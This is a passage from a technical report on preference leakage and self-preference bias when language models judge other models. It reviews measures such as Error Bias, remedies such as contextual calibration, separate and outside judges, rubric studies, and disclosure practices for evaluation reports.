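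*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that independent researchers also said evidence about Kimi K3 was lacking. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, initially said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By the end of September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

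The disputed accusations make it hard to choose a judge. If the American accusations are correct, a Claude, GPT or Gemini judge may be related to Kimi K3's teachers, and its verdict could make Kimi look closer to the American models than it is. If the ministry is correct about American companies, Chinese models have also influenced American ones. If neither is correct, an evaluator who excludes all these judges needlessly loses some of the best ones.

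This leaves very few judges to choose from. Of the 21 that Tang and colleagues ranked, 20 come from companies that are either alleged distillers or makers of the alleged teachers in the September advisory. The exception is Mistral Small 4, which ranked nineteenth. An evaluator who wanted a strong judge from outside the large American companies might well pick Kimi K2.6, which ranked fourth, but it may have learned from those companies' models.

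Even if an accusation of distillation were confirmed, the size of any bias would remain unknown. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and other traffic records. Such records can show who sent the requests, but not how much of a model's training data came from the answers. If a model learned from many teachers, there might also be no single judge that strongly favours it. Methods for tracing teachers could narrow down the candidates, though they are least reliable when the true teacher may not be among them.

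## Countermeasures and how well they work

An evaluator can correct a related judge's verdicts or choose a judge with no tie to the training data. Only Li and colleagues have directly compared corrections for preference leakage. Several other studies kept their judges separate from the training data, but none measured how much leakage this removed.

### Error Bias and the five remedies

The preference leakage score (PLS) can't show which of two judges is wrong. To test remedies, Li and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers that people had already compared, and introduced a measure called Error Bias. It is the judge's error rate in favour of the related model minus its error rate against that model:

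$$\text{Error Bias} = \frac{N_{O \to R}}{N_O} - \frac{N_{R \to O}}{N_R}.$$

Here $N_O$ is the number of pairs in which people preferred the other model's answer, and $N_{O \to R}$ is the number of those in which the judge chose the related model's answer. $N_R$ and $N_{R \to O}$ are the same counts with the two models swapped.

Suppose people preferred the other model in 120 of 200 pairs and the related model in 80. The judge wrongly picks the related model in 36 of the 120 (30%) and wrongly picks the other model in 10 of the 80 (12.5%). Error Bias is the difference, 17.5 points. In total, the judge picks the related model in 36 + 70 = 106 pairs (53%), while people preferred it in 80 (40%).

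An Error Bias of zero means only that the two error rates match. A judge that guessed at random would also score zero, so interpreting the score requires knowing the judge's accuracy, which Li and colleagues do not report for this test.

| Remedy | How it works | Error Bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.8 |
| Warning prompt | The instructions warn the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
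| Paraphrase | The judge sees reworded prompts or answers | 18.7 |
| Global calibration | One correction shifts every verdict | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | The correction depends on the kind of comparison | 7.3 |

Of the five remedies, only contextual calibration made a large difference. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary and give neither the number of pairs nor margins of error. With 500 pairs in each group and error rates like those in the example, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the other four remedies may have had no effect.

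Telling judges to be impartial probably failed because they had no obvious way to know which answers to treat with suspicion. In the recognition test, they could not identify their own students' answers.

### How contextual calibration works

Both kinds of calibration start from the probability $p$ that the judge assigns to the related model's answer being better. They estimate the judge's bias on a separate set of comparisons and subtract it. Li and colleagues describe this only in words, but a simple version would be

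$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - b_c,$$

where $p'$ is the corrected probability and $b_c$ is the bias in context $c$, such as programming questions. Global calibration uses a single $b$ for everything.

Suppose a judge has a bias of 0.8 in log-odds on programming questions and none on mathematics. If the two are equally common, global calibration subtracts 0.4 from both. A programming verdict of 60% for the related model falls to 50.1%, so the related model still wins. A mathematics verdict of 55%, which needed no correction, falls to 45%, so the related model now loses. Contextual calibration would lower the programming verdict to 40% and leave the mathematics verdict alone. Li and colleagues found that leakage was four times as high for programming as for mathematics, which suggests that such differences are common.

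This explains why a single correction can fail, but not why it made the bias worse. The global version may have shifted the judge towards an even split regardless of which answers were better. That would help the model that deserved fewer wins, and if this was the related model, Error Bias would rise.

The separate set needs human labels, because without them a judge's preference for one model can't be told apart from that model's real superiority. The labeled comparisons must also resemble the ones being tested, so a developer who trains a new student, or moves from medical questions to legal ones, may have to collect more labels. Li and colleagues did not test whether a correction learned on one student or benchmark works on another.

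A developer with enough suitable human labels could also estimate the human win rate directly and use the judge only to reduce the random error in that estimate. AGDe-Judge addresses the bias earlier, in the judge's training data, but it is meant for small judges that researchers train themselves.

### Two descriptions of the test set

The paper describes its test pairs inconsistently. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, but according to the appendix, one answer came from GPT-4 itself and the other from such a student. If the appendix is right, a judge that favoured GPT-4's answer over the student's would be showing self-preference, not preference leakage.

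The difference also affects how to interpret 17.8, because human labels contain mistakes. Suppose GPT-4 deserves to beat its student in 80 of 100 pairs, the labels are wrong in 15% of pairs, and the judge is perfect. The labels will favor the student in 29 pairs, but 12 of those labels are mistakes, so the judge appears to err towards GPT-4 in 41% of them. The labels will favor GPT-4 in the other 71 pairs, and the judge appears to err towards the student in 3 of those, or 4%. The difference gives this unbiased judge an Error Bias of 37 points.

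If the related model is instead a weak student that deserves only 20 wins in 100, the same labelling mistakes give a perfect judge an Error Bias of −37. An observed score of 17.8 would be strong evidence of favouritism. The main text's description therefore makes the result much more convincing than the appendix's. Under either description, all the remedies were compared with the same baseline, so contextual calibration clearly changed the verdicts, but whether it made them fairer depends partly on how accurate the labels were.

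Paraphrasing also performed differently here than in the feature-removal test, where rewriting the answers lowered the PLS for GPT and Gemini by more than a third. Both results can be correct, since rewriting may bring two judges' verdicts closer together, which lowers PLS, without bringing either closer to human opinion. The rewriting instructions and the students also differed between the tests. On current evidence, paraphrasing is not a dependable remedy.

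### One judge for training, another for testing

Using separate judges for training and evaluation avoids the need for a correction. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this approach for models that rank children's stories by how well they reflect a given culture. Gemma-2-9B wrote the stories for 343 combinations of age, moral and culture, and 33,052 stories passed the initial checks.

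Llama-3.1-8B scored the stories from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these scores to train the rankers and choose their settings. Yi-1.5-9B, from another family, scored the same stories, but the researchers used its scores only for the final test. Both judges returned usable scores for 17,965 stories. The researchers kept all the stories for each combination together, so no ranker was tested on a combination it had trained on.

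The table shows how closely each method's top five stories matched the best possible top five according to Yi. The measure, nDCG@5, gives 1 for a perfect match.

| Ranking method | nDCG@5 under Yi |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.571 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.615 |
| Llama's own scores | 0.689 |
| Ranker trained on Llama's scores | 0.577 |
| Second ranker, trained to imitate the first | 0.771 |

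Ordering by Llama's scores beats random order when Yi is the judge, so some of what Llama scores highly is not peculiar to Llama. More surprisingly, in the last two rows the imitator did far better than the ranker it imitated. Nahhas and colleagues suggest that the original ranker learned Llama's quirks along with its useful judgements, and that the imitator's simpler design filtered the quirks out.

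That explanation needs stronger evidence, because the result behind it is reported inconsistently. The imitator is 0.200 above random order in the main results but 0.384 above in the significance tests. One passage also describes the imitator as an off-the-shelf model with no training on the stories.

The study also cannot show how much leakage the separation removed, because the researchers never scored the rankers with Llama. If a ranker beat random order by 0.25 under Llama and 0.20 under Yi, the difference of 0.05 would be a rough upper limit on the leakage. The leakage could be smaller because a ranker trained to predict Llama's scores may also learn valid distinctions that Yi misses.

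Changing the judge can also hide real progress. Within each combination of age, moral and culture, Llama's and Yi's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.33, so a ranker could improve by Llama's standard but show little improvement by Yi's. An evaluator who uses a second judge therefore also needs evidence, preferably from people, that it measures the intended quality.

The setting is a mild test of preference leakage. Llama supplied verdicts rather than text, and the rankers only ordered Gemma's stories, so they had no writing style of their own for a judge to reward.

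### Barring the student's own vendor

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) presents a framework in which models write test questions, answer them and grade the answers. No judge may come from the same vendor as the student. The paper cites preference leakage as a reason for this rule and says the rule eliminates self-preference by design.

CoEval's rule excludes judges from the company that made the student's base model, but it doesn't account for who wrote the student's training data. For Li and colleagues' Mistral student, which was trained on Gemini's outputs, the rule would exclude judges made by Mistral and allow Gemini. In a comparison with GPT-4o's student on AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemini gave its own student a 63.2% win rate, while LLaMA, which had taught neither student, gave it 50.5%. An evaluator could therefore follow the rule and still report a clear win where an outside judge found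 a near tie.

Averaging over a panel would reduce the error without removing it. If Gemini were one of three judges and the other two agreed with LLaMA, the panel's average for the student would be 54.7%. To leave no gap, a rule against using related judges would have to cover every model that supplied the student's training data, including any whose verdicts were used for training, and every model the judge learned from.

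CoEval's experiments did not always follow the rule. For example, GPT-4o-mini was one of the students, and some panels included GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini itself. When Apartsin and Aperstein later removed judges that shared a student's vendor, no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016. They take this as a sign that a mixed panel already neutralizes the bias. But on the science questions, which had known answers, the three judges had agreed on every item, so removing one could not have changed anything. No experiment included a student trained on another vendor's outputs.

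CoEval can also give less weight to judges that disagree with the rest of the panel. This helps when some judges score at random. With six such judges added to a panel of four, the weighted scores had a correlation of 0.25 with the reference measure, compared with 0.16 for a simple average. The method fails when the bad judges share an error. Once five judges with the same error were on a panel with four competent ones, their scores became the consensus, so they received all the weight and the ranking was inverted.

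A panel of judges from different vendors could fail in the same way if all but one had been trained on outputs from the student's teacher. The method would then give less weight to the unrelated judge because it disagreed with the others.

### Re-scoring by outside judges

A developer who has used a related judge can have other judges rescore the same answers. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this for models trained with scores from GPT-5.4. The models learned both to write better answers and to predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give them. The researchers compared their method, SEE, with an adapted version of an earlier method and with the untrained base model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which had supplied training scores, then graded the outputs.

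Both outside judges ranked the three models built on Qwen3-4B in the same order as GPT-5.4 had on all four benchmarks, for both answer quality and prediction accuracy. Repeating the test with Llama-3-8B produced one reversal, in which SEE's win rate on Arena-Hard, as judged by Gemini, was 0.005 lower than the earlier method's.

An unchanged order is weak evidence against leakage, because both trained models had learned from GPT-5.4, and a bias towards such models could raise both scores without changing their order. Comparison with the base model is more useful. If GPT-5.4 favoured models trained on its scores, the improvement over the base model should be larger in its scores than in those of the outside judges. The table uses the published scores for the Qwen models to show SEE's gain in answer quality over the base model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

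| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 (training judge) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +0.060 | +0.024 | +0.036 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +0.004 | +0.023 | +0.015 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | +0.007 | +0.019 | +0.027 |
| WildBench 2 | +0.007 | +0.023 | +0.016 |

GPT-5.4's scores showed the largest gain only on HelpSteer2. On the other three benchmarks, both outside judges' scores showed larger gains than GPT-5.4's. This is evidence against strong, general leakage from a judge's scores, and it is consistent with Li and colleagues' low PLS for students trained on verdicts through direct preference optimization (DPO).

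Zhang and colleagues' results provide little evidence about students trained on a judge's text, where Li and colleagues found most of the effect. Zhang and colleagues also trained each model only once and collected no human labels. The judges may use the scale differently, so small differences between their gains are hard to interpret. Re-scoring is still one of the easiest checks to adopt because it needs no new training or answers.

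### Rubrics

A rubric divides an evaluation into specific criteria, such as whether an answer contains no commas, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. This should leave less room for the judge's own preferences. Two 2026 studies of rubrics reached opposite conclusions about same-family preference.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check. Some came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions on things like format. The others were 5,685 tests for programs written to solve LiveCodeBench problems. Twelve models from five families wrote answers and judged them.

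For each judge, the researchers calculated how often it marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided this rate for models related to the judge by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no same-family preference. The table gives the ratios for six of the judges, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 (0.63 to 1.75) | 11.91 (9.89 to 14.29) |
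| GPT-oss-120B | 1.50 (1.00 to 2.16) | 8.95 (7.76 to 10.29) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 (0.90 to 1.37) | 1.62 (1.48 to 1.77) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.18 (1.07 to 1.29) | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.34) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) | 1.20 (1.17 to 1.23) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.07) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |

The two very large ratios call for careful interpretation. GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming tests correctly, so it rarely passed an unrelated model's faulty code, and dividing by that small rate produces a large ratio. A strong model's bugs may also be harder to spot. To check this for judges grading their own code, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, while GPT-oss-120B's fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group.

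Shared misunderstandings, as well as favouritism, may inflate scores. A model that misunderstands a problem may write a faulty program and then, for the same reason, judge it correct. A related model with similar training could make the same mistake. Such a misunderstanding differs from a preference for familiar style, and a student trained on a teacher's answers might inherit one without the other.

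Majority votes helped with code. When judges from all five families voted, the ratio for GPT-5's own programs fell from 20.2 to 4.2, but on IFEval the vote did not clearly reduce the ratio for any of the five judges. More reasoning did not help on IFEval either. Claude Sonnet's ratio for its own answers was 1.56 at low reasoning effort and 1.63 at high. Li and colleagues' comparison also found only a small effect from step-by-step reasoning.

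Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no same-family preference. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers three times. They had the official answers for 16 of the questions when grading, and for most questions they also had the examiners' scoring criteria. On average, Luna gave its own answers 87.4% of full marks and Sonnet's answers 88.6%. Sonnet gave Luna's answers 86.1% and its own 86.4%.

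Lin writes that each family's judges scored the other family marginally higher, but the reported averages show Sonnet's judges scoring their own family 0.003 higher. This error doesn't change the conclusion, because both sets of judges rated Sonnet's answers slightly higher and the gap was wider among Luna's judges, the reverse of what favouritism would produce.

Much of the disagreement between the studies could come from how they measured bias. Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that answers had failed, while Lin averaged over all marks, and the answers in Lin's study lost only about 13% of them. Suppose a judge wrongly restored 10% of the marks a related model had lost and 5% of those an unrelated model had lost. Pombal and colleagues' ratio would be 2, but the related model's average score would rise by only 0.0065 more than the unrelated model's, a difference too small to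 distinguish from chance with 24 questions.

Another difference is that Lin's judges could usually compare an answer with the official one, whereas a judge of code had to work out for itself whether the program would pass. In an experiment on 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answers, and the judges agreed with one another as well as before. When Lin removed the official answers as well, agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and scores rose by 0.074. Lin does not report whether a same-family preference then appeared, so the study can't show that the official answers had been preventing one.

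Neither study included a student trained on a judge's outputs. Pombal and colleagues treated models as related if they shared a family name, and noted that how to measure relatedness through distillation is still an open question. For preference leakage, the two studies support at most the conclusion that a reference answer from an independent source should limit how much style affects the judge's scores. A rubric leaves more room for bias when its criteria are matters of opinion. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by people, judges overrated their own answers more on communication than on accuracy.

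### What a report should disclose

Since no remedy is known to remove the bias, readers of an evaluation need enough information to check for it themselves. A report should name the teacher models that wrote the training examples, as Chaganti's did, and any models that only filtered examples or supplied verdicts. It should also give each model's approximate share of the training data.

The report should also give the judge's exact version and its lineage, meaning its base model and any models whose text or verdicts it was trained on. If the judge's developer has not published the lineage, the report should say it is unknown.

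Finally, the report should include results from at least one judge with no known tie to the data generators. For the Mistral model trained on Gemini's outputs, it would give the result with LLaMA as judge beside the result with Gemini as judge. Readers would see from the gap that they shouldn't rely on the higher result without human verdicts.

Evaluators should report each judge's results separately, even if the headline figure is a panel average. If a judge later turns out to have learned from the student's teacher, readers can remove its verdicts and recalculate the score. Also publishing the answers would let other researchers regrade them with newer judges.
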